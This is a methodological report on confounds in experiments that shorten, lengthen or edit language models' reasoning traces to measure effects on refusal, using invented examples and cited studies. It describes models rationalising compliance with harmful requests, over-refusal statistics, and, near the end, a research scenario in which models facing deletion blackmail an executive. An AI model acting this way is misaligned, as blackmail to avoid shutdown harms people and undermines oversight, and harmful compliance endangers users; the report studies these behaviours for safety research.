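# Validity threats in experiments that alter a model's reasoning to test how its length affects safety

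## How experimenters change a model's reasoning, and what they want to learn

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. In experiments on reasoning length, researchers shorten, lengthen or edit those steps and then count how often the model refuses harmful requests. They want to know whether the amount of reasoning by itself makes a model safer or less safe. They can easily get the wrong answer, because changing the length of the reasoning usually changes other things too, results vary from run to run, and the software that judges the model's answers makes mistakes.

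### Traces, answers and chance

After the user's prompt, a reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, enclosed in special markers, and then its final answer. It produces both one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chat model without a trace has to commit to refusing or helping in the first words of its reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that in a reasoning model, the decision could come at any point in the trace.

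At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different traces and opposite answers. A rollout is one complete run from a given starting text. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single rollout is not enough to support causal claims, because the model defines a distribution of possible traces.

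Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much of the variation in refusals depends on the reasoning trace. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, sampled five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, and scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If half of a prompt's traces led only to refusals and the other half only to full compliance, the standard deviation would be 0.5 for the prompt as a whole and zero with the trace fixed. Each model had some prompts close to that extreme. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation with the trace fixed was only 0.003. The content of the trace a model writes can vary along with its length, so these results clearly show that the trace matters but not whether its length does.

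### Refusal, attack success and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Either rate can mislead on its own. For example, a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an attack success rate of 86.9% and an over-refusal rate of 6.0%, compared with 26.5% and 44.9% for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers deliberately picked difficult prompts, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

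An answer that does not refuse may still fail to comply because it is evasive, garbled or cut off. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) therefore labels refusal and harm separately. The attack success rate equals 100% minus the refusal rate on harmful prompts only if every answer counts as either a refusal or harmful.

### The disputed question

Longer reasoning could make a model safer or less safe. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that extra reasoning may help a model apply its safety rules to requests unlike those in its training. But *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that justify helping with harmful requests, for instance by assuming without evidence that the user means well. A longer trace could give such assumptions more chances to appear. Both effects could occur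 in the same model, and their balance might depend on the kind of prompt. In line with this, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports benefits in some settings and harm in others.

### Why naturally long and short traces cannot settle it

The simplest study collects ordinary rollouts, sorts them by trace length and compares the answers. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between answers with and without a trace. After training on reasoning data, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote a trace before only some answers. Of the answers that followed a trace, 41.7% were harmful, against 1.9% of the rest. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 39.2% and 4.2%. The paper attributes the loss of safety mainly to the extended thinking. That may be right, but the experimenters didn't control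 which prompts got a trace, and the prompts that led to one could have drawn harmful answers anyway.

This is confounding, in which a third factor (here the prompt) influences both the length of the trace and the decision. Prompts do influence length. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a model trained to reason about safety used about 290 tokens on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice it might be unqualified to give, where the proper response is less obvious. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports longer responses to harmless prompts than to harmful ones in two model families. Outside safety, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that models produce longer traces on puzzles that take people longer, though the correlations were modest (0.16 to 0.30).

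The prompt also affects the decision. According to *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models rarely fulfil a harmful request stated openly in the text, but they refuse less reliably when they must piece the harmful aim together from fragments. Requests split up this way presumably also require more reasoning.

A hypothetical example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a model refuses 90% of 100 blunt prompts and 40% of 100 ambiguous ones, and the length of its reasoning has no effect on these rates. But it writes short traces for 80 of the blunt prompts and long traces for 80 of the ambiguous ones.

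| Prompts | Refusals after short traces | Refusals after long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Ambiguous | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| All | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Long traces seem to cost 30 percentage points of refusal. Within each row the rates are identical.

One obvious fix is to compare rollouts of the same prompt. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics and science, where hard questions produce both longer traces and more wrong answers. They sampled 16 traces per question and subtracted the question's average length and average accuracy before looking for a correlation. In most of the ten models they tested, the shorter traces for a given question were more often right. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) found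 the same with 20 answers per question. The shortest answers were up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest, although harder questions still needed longer traces overall.

Holding the prompt fixed removes one confounder, but whatever happened inside the trace to make it long is still a confounder. For example, a model that makes a mistake uses extra tokens to backtrack. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) notes that length may reflect the difficulty of a question, or the extra text may itself introduce errors. The link between length and failure also varies by model. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), unusually long traces were associated with failure in DeepSeek-R1 but hardly at all in Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

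*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example, using competition mathematics. When the researchers forced their model to reason for longer, its accuracy on a set of 30 problems rose from 50% to 57%. They then resampled each problem, without altering the traces, until a trace came in under a length limit. Accuracy fell as that limit rose, which they attribute to short traces tending to be on the right track from the start. The gain from forcing amounts to two problems out of 30, so it is weak evidence that longer reasoning helps. Still, the same model showed opposite trends depending on whether the researchers lengthened its traces or selected them by length.

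Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They ranked five natural answers to each question by length and, separately, asked for more or less reasoning. On simple counting questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% between the shortest and longest natural traces. The drop did not appear when they varied the requested length instead.

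In safety experiments, a model's decision to refuse or comply may determine the length of its reasoning, rather than the other way around. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied prompts that one small model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. In many cases, the first sentence of the trace determined the result. With one opening sentence the model complied almost fully across 15 rollouts, and with another of nearly the same meaning it refused in all 15. An outcome is locked when nearly all rollouts from that point in the trace end in the same decision. If a refusal takes three sentences to justify and a detailed answer takes thirty to plan, traces that end in compliance will be longer even though their length did not affect the decision.

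### The main operations

For these reasons researchers intervene: they set the length or the content of the reasoning themselves.

In a forced stop, the experimenter cuts the reasoning trace at a chosen point and inserts the marker that closes it, and the model goes on to its answer. In forced continuation, the software blocks that marker when the model is about to produce it, and usually adds a word such as "Wait", so that the model keeps reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues developed both methods under the name "budget forcing". Ri and colleagues block the marker without adding a word.

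Some models have a built-in effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which is meant to increase or reduce reasoning without editing the trace. Such settings can control length only loosely. Gema and colleagues requested token budgets in the prompt, or used the built-in levels where a model had them, and found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the actual length of the reasoning. For a condition with no reasoning, they switched off the thinking mode or used a prefill (text placed in the model's own turn for it to continue) containing an empty trace.

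Researchers can also insert or replace sentences, which changes the trace's content and often its length. Macar and colleagues distinguish on-policy text, which the model could plausibly have produced at that point, from off-policy text, which it would have been unlikely to produce, such as a sentence the experimenter wrote by hand.

In resampling, experimenters keep the trace up to a chosen point and have the model regenerate everything after it many times. Yamaguchi and colleagues drew 10 continuations after each sentence, and Macar and colleagues drew 100. The spread of answers shows how much the decision could still change at that point.

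### Causal, faked and hidden effects

The causal effect of a setting is the difference in refusal rate that the same prompts would show under two settings. For prompt *i*, write p*ᵢ*(long) for the probability that a rollout under the long setting ends in refusal, and p*ᵢ*(short) for the probability under the short one. Over *n* prompts,

effect = (1/*n*) × Σ [p*ᵢ*(long) − p*ᵢ*(short)].

A positive value means that the long setting produces more refusals, which is safer on harmful prompts. An experimenter can run a language model on each prompt from an identical starting point under both settings, whereas a doctor cannot give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. The experimenter still has to estimate the refusal probabilities from samples, because each rollout yields only one refusal or one compliance.

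An experiment that compares two reasoning lengths should test every prompt at both. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) rightly proposes varying only the permitted number of reasoning steps while keeping the prompts and sampling settings fixed. But its plan gives more steps to attempts that failed and fewer to attempts that succeeded. If a model solves a task half the time by luck, half of its failures will become successes on a second try with no extra steps, and half of its successes will become failures with none removed. Unless the sampling is deterministic, both changes make longer reasoning look better than it is. Re-running the same attempts with their original step limits would show how much of the difference is due to luck.

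Even with the same prompts on both sides, the number that comes out of an experiment is a sum:

measured difference = effect of length + effect of whatever else the operation changed + sampling error + grading error.

A faked effect is a measured difference that length did not cause. If length does nothing and an inserted word raises refusals by 8 points, longer reasoning appears to have an 8-point benefit. A hidden effect is a real effect of length that the measurement misses. If longer reasoning lowers refusals by 8 points while the inserted word raises them by 8, the two effects cancel and the experiment measures no change.

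### An invented experiment

The running example in this report is a hypothetical experiment with invented figures. A team runs each of 200 harmful prompts through one reasoning model under two conditions. In the short condition, the team uses a forced stop to close the reasoning at 500 tokens. In the long condition, it uses forced continuation, adding "Wait" whenever the model starts to end its reasoning early. It closes the reasoning once the trace reaches 4,000 tokens. Without intervention, the model would usually stop between those two lengths, so the team alters most traces in both conditions.

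The team begins with one rollout per prompt in each condition, or 400 answers in all. A language model then labels each answer as refusal or compliance. It is given the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning trace. The team subtracts the short condition's refusal rate from the long condition's and plans to report the difference as the effect of reasoning length on safety.

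## What changes besides length when reasoning is cut or extended

In the invented experiment, the team changes several other things along with the length of the reasoning. Most of the short traces break off in the middle of an argument, and most of the long ones contain at least one added "Wait". Suppose the model refuses 74% of the harmful prompts in the long condition and 62% in the short one. The team cannot tell from these figures how much of the 12-point difference comes from the extra 3,500 tokens.

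### One treatment, several versions

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011) offers a framework from medical statistics for this problem. In its example, surgery has several versions because surgeons differ in skill, and a patient's outcome can depend on who operates. The paper writes the outcome as a function of both the treatment and the version. In reasoning experiments, the treatment is the length of the reasoning, and the version is the method the experimenter used to reach that length. The outcome is then Y(length, version), which equals 1 if a rollout ends in refusal and 0 if it ends in compliance.

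With E for the average over prompts and rollouts, the team measures

E[Y(4,000, "Wait")] − E[Y(500, stop)].

Both the length and the version differ between the two terms. Now imagine another method, *r*, that can produce either length. The measured difference is then the sum of three parts:

- E[Y(4,000, "Wait")] − E[Y(4,000, *r*)], the effect of using "Wait" instead of *r*
- E[Y(4,000, *r*)] − E[Y(500, *r*)], the effect of length with the method held constant
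- E[Y(500, *r*)] − E[Y(500, stop)], the effect of using *r* instead of a forced stop

If *r* gave 70% refusals at both lengths, the parts would be 4, 0 and 8 points. The team would report a 12-point benefit of longer reasoning even though length had no effect.

The problem disappears if every method of reaching a given length leads to the same outcome, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. VanderWeele and Hernán note that it can hold for one outcome and fail for another. So even if the method doesn't matter for mathematical accuracy, it may still matter for refusals.

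Epidemiologists have argued over the same difficulty with body weight. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman criticised studies of obesity and mortality for not specifying how body mass index was supposed to change. They argued that different ways of changing it, such as diet and exercise, may lead to different risks of death even if the resulting index is the same. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) quotes and disputes this argument. On his Harvard web page, Hernán lists the effect of obesity on mortality among questions that people take for granted but that aren't good scientific questions.

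The problem is harder to avoid with text, because changing one property of a text means changing its words, which can change other properties too. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call such a property a latent treatment. Their example is the negativity of a campaign advertisement. An advertisement that attacks an opponent may also focus more on character and less on policy, and either the negativity or the topic could affect whether people vote. Randomly assigning readers to advertisements doesn't help, because the advertisements themselves differ in both ways. Fong and Grimmer found that, of 29 survey experiments in two leading political science journals, 66% were open to this kind of confounding and 97% used a single text per condition. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, give the example of angry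 reviews, which also tend to contain profanity.

The length of a reasoning trace is a latent treatment in this sense. A longer trace usually contains more considerations, more repetitions of the request and more changes of direction. Which of these change, and by how much, depends on how the experimenter cuts or extends the trace.

### Cutting the trace

A forced stop removes everything the model would have written after the cut and determines which words come last. If a trace breaks off after "The user might be a researcher" and before "but nothing in the request supports that", the model has to answer with the possible justification but not the objection to it. A cut ten tokens later would keep the objection and leave a trace of nearly the same length.

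The result stated at the end of a trace can strongly affect a model's answer. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to arithmetic and word problems, altered digits in the results at the end of the reasoning, and left the steps intact. They presented the altered text to several models as the model's earlier thinking. Models that could solve the problems unaided often adopted the wrong result. On word problems with one altered digit and no warning, DeepSeek-R1 showed no resistance on average, while o3-mini resisted fully. But o3-mini did worse when the prompt warned that the earlier thinking was or might be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped reasoning and never produced an answer. The experiment used only six word problems, and the altered text was in the prompt rather than in the model's own turn, so the size of the effect may not carry over to forced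 stops. Still, a cut that leaves a different conclusion at the end could plausibly change the decision for that reason alone.

The evidence on mid-sentence cuts is more reassuring. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) let models from five open-weight families finish their traces on mathematics and programming problems. They then cut each trace after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and had the model answer from what remained. Accuracy generally rose with the share of the trace they kept. The trends stayed the same when they moved the cuts to the ends of paragraphs in a test of Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Mathematics may be a favourable case, though, because a partial calculation is usually correct as far as it goes, while a debate about a harmful request may favour the wrong side when it is cut halfway.

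Experimenters also differ in what they insert at the cut. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a method that adds the closing marker and then the words "Final Answer:". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", appends the stop phrase that the developers of Qwen3 use. Wu and colleagues warned the models in the system prompt that the user might interrupt. These additions may be harmless in mathematics, but on a harmful prompt, words that presuppose an answer could make a refusal less likely. The experimenter would then wrongly attribute the extra compliance to short reasoning.

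Even when a stop phrase has fixed wording, the share of traces containing it can vary with the length cap. *Entertain, then Cancel* compares caps from 64 to 2,048 tokens and treats them as changing only the number of thinking tokens. But the software adds the phrase only to traces that reach the cap. If 95% of traces ran past 64 tokens and 30% ran past 2,048, the phrase would appear in 95% of traces at the lowest cap and 30% at the highest.

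Cutting every trace at the same percentage leaves different numbers of tokens. Wu and colleagues mostly used percentages because trace lengths vary so much between problems and models. At 30%, a 400-token trace keeps 120 tokens and an 8,000-token trace keeps 2,400, so a plot of refusals against tokens kept would reintroduce confounding by the prompt. A fixed token limit instead removes a different percentage of each trace. At 500 tokens, a 520-token trace loses 4% and a 3,500-token trace loses 86%.

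To separate the two, Wu and colleagues sorted competition problems into eight groups by the length of the uncut trace, then compared cuts by absolute length within each group. In three of the models, cutting had almost no effect on accuracy for the problems with the shortest traces, lowered it in the middle groups, and made little difference for the problems with the longest traces, where the models did badly even without cuts. A safety team could also group its prompts by trace length in unaltered runs.

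### Reasoning that moves into the answer

A model may keep reasoning in its answer after its trace is closed. Wu and colleagues found that, on the harder problems, early cuts often led to longer answers, sometimes ten times as long as those after full traces. They call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, the models reasoned in code comments. One example in the paper contains dozens of comment lines in which the model proposes a condition, tests it on sample inputs, gives it up and starts again.

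Reasoning that spills over into the answer makes the short condition longer than the experimenter intended. Suppose longer reasoning raises refusals by 7 points for every 3,500 tokens. After a forced stop at 500 tokens, the model writes another 850 tokens of reasoning into its answer, but after 4,000 tokens it writes none. The real gap between the conditions is 4,000 − 1,350 = 2,650 tokens, so the team measures an effect of 7 × 2,650 / 3,500 = 5.3 points instead of 7. The spilled text also goes to the automated grader, which may misread it.

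Common ways of checking length miss reasoning that continues in the answer. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, count thinking tokens and score a method's control by how often the count stays within preset limits. A forced stop could therefore get a perfect score even if the model kept reasoning in its answer.

The amount of spill-over depends on the model and the task. Wu and colleagues found more of it in small Qwen3 models than in large ones, and more in GPT-OSS-20B than in GPT-OSS-120B. Prompting Qwen3-8B to reason in compact drafts did not remove it. When they cut those drafts at 30%, the model's answers were 1.38 times as long as without a cut on competition mathematics and 6.27 times as long on programming. If one model seems less sensitive to short reasoning than another, it may be doing more of the missing reasoning in its answer.

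An experimenter can try to keep reasoning from spilling over into the answer by starting it in the required format, such as an open box for a number. In the same study, this tended to shorten answers in mathematics but also lowered accuracy. It had little effect in programming, where the models could still reason in comments. In safety experiments, as already mentioned, a prepared slot for the answer also leaves less room for a refusal.

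Counting tokens is a better remedy. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compares answers with and without a reasoning trace at roughly equal total length. It first measures how many tokens the model uses without a trace, then sets a slightly lower limit for the runs with one. Total length would be a poor measure in a safety experiment, however, because a refusal may take two sentences and a compliant answer two pages. The team should count only the tokens in which the model deliberates before it decides. Wu and colleagues observed Qwen3-1.7B giving its answer first and its reasoning afterwards, in which case the reasoning cannot have influenced the answer.

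### Extending the trace

Besides keeping the trace open, an inserted "Wait" suggests that something was wrong with what came before.

Guojun Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple*, tested forced stops and forced continuation separately on 30 competition problems. Lowering the maximum length reduced accuracy in all four models where a limit could be enforced. Adding "Wait" left accuracy steady in two of five models and made it fluctuate in the other three, which switched between answers to the same problem. Wu concludes that accuracy rises with length mostly because cutting the reasoning lowers it. A plot that combines cut and extended traces can therefore slope upwards even if extending them doesn't improve accuracy.

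Often the extra tokens contained no new reasoning. In repeated runs, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept the same answer 98.9% of the time after the first "Wait", and its accuracy stayed at 77.8% throughout. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response verbatim 86.7% of the time. A trace that states one 1,300-token argument three times is close to 4,000 tokens long but contains hardly any more reasoning than one that states it once. Unlike in ordinary forced continuation, the software in these runs added "Wait" after the model had completed its response and given an answer.

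Other tests found little benefit or some harm. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), forced continuation barely changed the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and could lower that of a 70-billion-parameter one. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that adding "Wait" up to 20 times lengthened the average trace from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens while accuracy fell steadily. The paper suggests that "Wait" encourages second-guessing in models that already check their own work. That is plausible, but comparing these runs with ordinary ones cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of 8,000 more tokens.

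*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) attributes even the early gains from such prompts to greater variance in the responses, not to better reasoning. In a safety experiment, extra variance could look like a change in values. Suppose "Wait" reverses one decision in ten, whichever way the model was leaning. A model that refuses 80% of harmful prompts would lose 8 points and gain 2, ending at 74%, while one that refuses 20% would end at 26%. "Wait" would then seem to make the cautious model less safe and the permissive one safer. If it reversed compliance more often than refusal, it could also raise the refusal rate of a cautious model, as in the running example.

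### Effort settings and padding

An effort setting changes the length of reasoning without inserting words into the trace, but it does so through instructions or training. *Entertain, then Cancel* points out that the effort levels of GPT-OSS and the switch that turns thinking off also alter the system prompt or the template (the fixed text around a conversation). It therefore uses them to compare modes and bases its claims about the amount of reasoning on capped traces. A model set to low effort may also write clipped notes instead of full arguments, or skip considering the user's motives.

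Asking a model to answer quickly can also make it stop reasoning almost immediately or write more. Wu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the reasoning trace saying that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible, then let the model continue. On hard tasks, accuracy fell by up to 30%. Much of the loss came from what they call panic, in which the model closes its trace after using less than 1% of its remaining space. When the request was placed 30% of the way through the trace, GPT-OSS-20B did this in 30.5% of runs on competition mathematics. When the request came near the end, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it. An average length for the "fast" condition would therefore combine runs in which the model shortened its reasoning, abandoned it or extended it.

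Padding fills the trace with tokens that carry no ordinary reasoning, such as a row of dots or a repeated neutral sentence. It is mainly useful as a control because, like added reasoning, it gives the model more computation before it answers and puts the user's request further back in the text, but it contains no argument. The team could add 3,500 tokens of padding to each 500-token trace before closing it. If refusals rose as much as they did with 3,500 tokens of reasoning, the content of that reasoning would be unlikely to explain the increase.

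A null result would be less informative, because models may ignore dots. Padding is also not neutral. A model would rarely write thousands of dots by itself, and seeing them might confuse it or lead it to infer that someone has interfered. Testing whether the particular filler matters requires at least two different kinds of padding.

### Whether "length alone" means anything

A critic could argue that trying to isolate the effect of length is misdirected. On this view, tokens always carry content, so reasoning cannot be lengthened with everything else unchanged, and "the effect of length alone" has no meaning. This applies Hernán and Taubman's argument about obesity to text. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* gives the general rule, adopted by several authors, that a variable is suitable for causal study only if interventions on it are well defined.

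Pearl, a computer scientist, rejects that rule. He defines the effect of a variable as what would follow from an ideal, minimal change to it, whether or not anyone can make that change. For example, it makes sense to ask how the pressure in a tyre affects the ride, even though nobody can change the pressure without changing the tyre's volume, its temperature or the amount of gas in it. The side effects of real tools are a practical problem and do not make the question meaningless.

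His reply works better for tyres than for reasoning traces. Tyre pressure has the same effect on the road regardless of what produced it, but a language model responds to the particular tokens in front of it. Fong and Grimmer state that averaging over the other features of a text requires every combination of those features to occur both with and without the treatment. A trace that examines ten possible motives in detail fails this condition, because no 500-token trace could do the same. The critic is right about features like that, since they allow no comparison at equal content.

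Despite the critic's argument, researchers can still estimate the effect of a named operation. *Causal Inference* (2024), an epidemiology textbook, explains that interventions are well defined in a randomised experiment whose participants follow the protocol perfectly, as software does. "A forced stop at 500 tokens with this marker" therefore has a definite effect on refusals, even if "short reasoning" does not. A company that caps reasoning at 500 tokens to save money may need to know this effect, regardless of whether it comes from the lost content or the abrupt ending. VanderWeele and Hernán make a similar point about patients who cannot choose their surgeon, for whom the average result of surgery is the relevant one. The conclusion is narrower, however, because a result about a cap need not apply to an effort setting.

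### Controls

To draw conclusions about length in general, a researcher needs to compare several ways of reaching the same length. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) did this for accuracy, using 312 samples in which a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had written more than 8,000 tokens without being forced to. Between 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, accuracy was 52.1% for natural traces and 52.4% for forced ones. Between 12,000 and 16,000, it was 47.3% and 48.2%. The paper concludes that the decline is not an artefact of forcing. The similar figures support this, but long natural traces tend to come from hard problems, so the two declines could have different causes. Comparing both kinds of trace on the same problems would be a stronger test.

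Every experiment should also include unaltered runs. Without them, the team cannot tell whether its short condition lowered refusals or its long condition raised them.

Another easy control is to cut and restart the reasoning without changing it. The software stops the model at 500 tokens, feeds the same text back and lets it continue, with no marker or added word. Refusals should match those in the unaltered runs, apart from chance differences. If they don't, the stopping and restarting procedure is itself affecting the results. A cut inside a word can make the model read different tokens from the ones it wrote, and chat software may drop or reformat the trace. Wu and colleagues had a similar formatting problem when they interrupted the model with a new user message. Qwen3 supports only one block of reasoning, and after the interruption it often failed to open and close that block correctly.

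For forced continuation, the team can replace "Wait" with a neutral insertion of the same length, such as "Next", at the same points. It should try several neutral insertions, following Fong and Grimmer, who recommend many texts per condition so that the result does not depend on the quirks of one wording. As a further check, the team can block the closing marker without adding anything, as Ri and colleagues did.

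Here is how these controls might turn out in the running example, leaving sampling error aside:

| Condition | Tokens in the trace | Reasoning tokens in the answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1,500 on average | 10 | 70% |
| Cut at 500 and restarted, nothing changed | 1,500 on average | 10 | 70% |
| Forced stop at exactly 500 | 500 | 600 | 62% |
| Forced stop at the paragraph end nearest 500 | about 500 | 600 | 70% |
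| Forced continuation with "Next" | 4,000 | 10 | 70% |
| Forced continuation with "Wait" | 4,000 | 10 | 74% |

The restart works correctly, so the software did not cause the difference. Changing "Wait" to "Next" removes 4 points of the original 12-point difference in refusal rate, and moving the cut to the end of a paragraph removes the other 8. With both changes, the long and short conditions have the same refusal rate. But the model wrote 600 tokens of reasoning into its answers after the forced stops, so the team compared about 1,100 tokens of reasoning with about 4,000 and still doesn't know what the model would do with only 500.

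## Inserted text the model would not have written

Forced continuation adds words such as "Wait" and "Next", which are common in reasoning traces but which a model would rarely write just after reaching a conclusion. Other experimenters insert whole sentences. Researchers disagree about whether such insertions make the effect of reasoning look smaller or larger than it is.

### Measuring how foreign a sentence is

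An experimenter who can read the model's token probabilities can measure how far off-policy a sentence is, in the sense that Macar and colleagues give the term. Write *c* for the prompt and the trace up to the insertion, and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the inserted sentence. Then

p(sentence | *c*) = p(t₁ | *c*) × p(t₂ | *c*, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | *c*, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

This product is tiny for any long sentence, including those the model writes itself. Ten tokens with a probability of 1/2 each have a joint probability of about 1 in 1,000. A fairer measure is the average surprisal, −log₂ p(sentence | *c*) / *n*, which is 1 bit per token in this example. The experimenter can compare it with the surprisal of sentences that the model samples at the same point. An average can hide a single unlikely token, though. If one of the ten tokens had a probability of 1 in 10,000, it would contribute 13.3 bits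 but raise the average only to 2.2, so the highest surprisal of any token is worth reporting too.

Macar and colleagues count a sentence from the same model's trace in another context as off-policy, because the model wrote it in response to different text. But whether a sentence is on-policy or off-policy depends on its position, regardless of who wrote it. A sentence about a keycard makes no sense in a trace that never mentioned one, while "But I'm not sure" could appear almost anywhere. Some of the sentences they borrowed this way may therefore have been quite probable where they were inserted.

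Further evidence suggests that it matters little who wrote the inserted text. Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted 15 models' solutions to mathematics problems with the opening of a solution to a different problem. On problems that all the models normally solved, they still reached the right answer an average of 74.9% of the time when they had written the inserted passage themselves, and 74.4% when other models had written it.

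The probability of a wording also differs from the probability of the idea it expresses. For example, a model might express doubt in a third of its samples and never use the same words twice. Macar and colleagues gave an AI agent access to the token probabilities while it composed insertions, and its sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. They suggest that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw token probability. Another possible explanation is that the agent's sentences differed in meaning from the resampled ones.

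### Why typed and sampled text are equivalent

A language model computes the probabilities for its next token from the tokens before it. The software stores intermediate results to save time, but those too depend only on the tokens. Suppose that after 300 tokens of reasoning, a model samples the sentence "The user gave no reason for needing this." In a second run, an experimenter types that sentence after the same 300 tokens. Both runs now contain identical text, so the model assigns identical probabilities to everything that could follow:

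p(refusal | *c*, sentence sampled) = p(refusal | *c*, sentence typed).

Typing a sentence into the model's reasoning therefore introduces no hidden confounding that sampling the sentence would avoid. In medicine, patients who choose a treatment may differ in unrecorded ways from patients assigned to it at random. Here, anything that could influence both the choice of sentence and the later decision is in *c*, which is the same in both runs. The only other influence on the choice of sentence is the random draw, which does not affect later draws.

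If resampling and typing in a sentence give different results, they must be inserting different sentences. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the time from some point in its trace, 90% after a specific doubt about the user's reasons, and 62% after a vague "I'm not sure". When the model expresses doubt unprompted, it uses the specific wording 80% of the time and the vague wording otherwise. Resampling then gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 62 = 84.4% refusals, so the measured effect of doubt is about 24 points. Typing the vague sentence gives an effect of 2 points, and typing the specific one gives 30.

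All this applies at a fixed point in a fixed trace. Comparing traces that happen to contain a sentence with traces that don't would reintroduce confounding, since the earlier text affects both whether the sentence appears and what the model decides.

The equivalence also fails if the two runs look the same on screen but contain different tokens. Software that tokenizes an insertion separately may attach a space to the end of the old text instead of the start of the new word. Reasoning models also usually put two line breaks between steps, and *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) uses these breaks to divide traces into steps. An insertion without them will look unlike the model's own text. Comparing the token sequences directly catches both problems.

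Hidden reasoning is harder to deal with. If a company shows users only a summary of the reasoning trace, the same visible sentence can accompany different hidden text, so inserting that sentence doesn't reproduce the reasoning that led to it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also lists several experimental model designs that carry part of the reasoning in internal states instead of words. Ordinary open-weight models have neither problem. They may still detect an inserted sentence, but only because it fits badly with the surrounding text.

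### The blackmail experiments

Macar and colleagues compared the two methods in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario in which an AI model has access to a company's email. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. The researchers used four open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, a Nemotron model from Nvidia and two Qwen models. For each, they collected 20 base traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence to find which positions most influenced the outcome.

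At the five most influential positions in each trace, the researchers inserted sentences that might deter the model. These expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or consequences, proposed alternatives, called for a pause or questioned the approach. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in other contexts. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model generate candidates at the same position and kept those that expressed the intended idea, using sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to judge similarity.

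The off-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues found the same pattern in a whistleblowing scenario and at randomly chosen positions.

They also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it to see how the model immediately responded. A model could continue as before, acknowledge the sentence without changing its plan, or change its plan. The table shows the percentage of each response, but omits acknowledgements for whistleblowing and mathematics.

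| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 26.1 | 9.7 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 10.3 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
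| Resampled | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences shifted the plan 67% of the time and off-policy sentences 62% to 65%, a small gap given the large difference in final decisions. The model ignored 11% of resampled sentences and 25% to 28% of off-policy ones. This gap is larger, but mostly because the model more often acknowledged resampled sentences without changing its plan.

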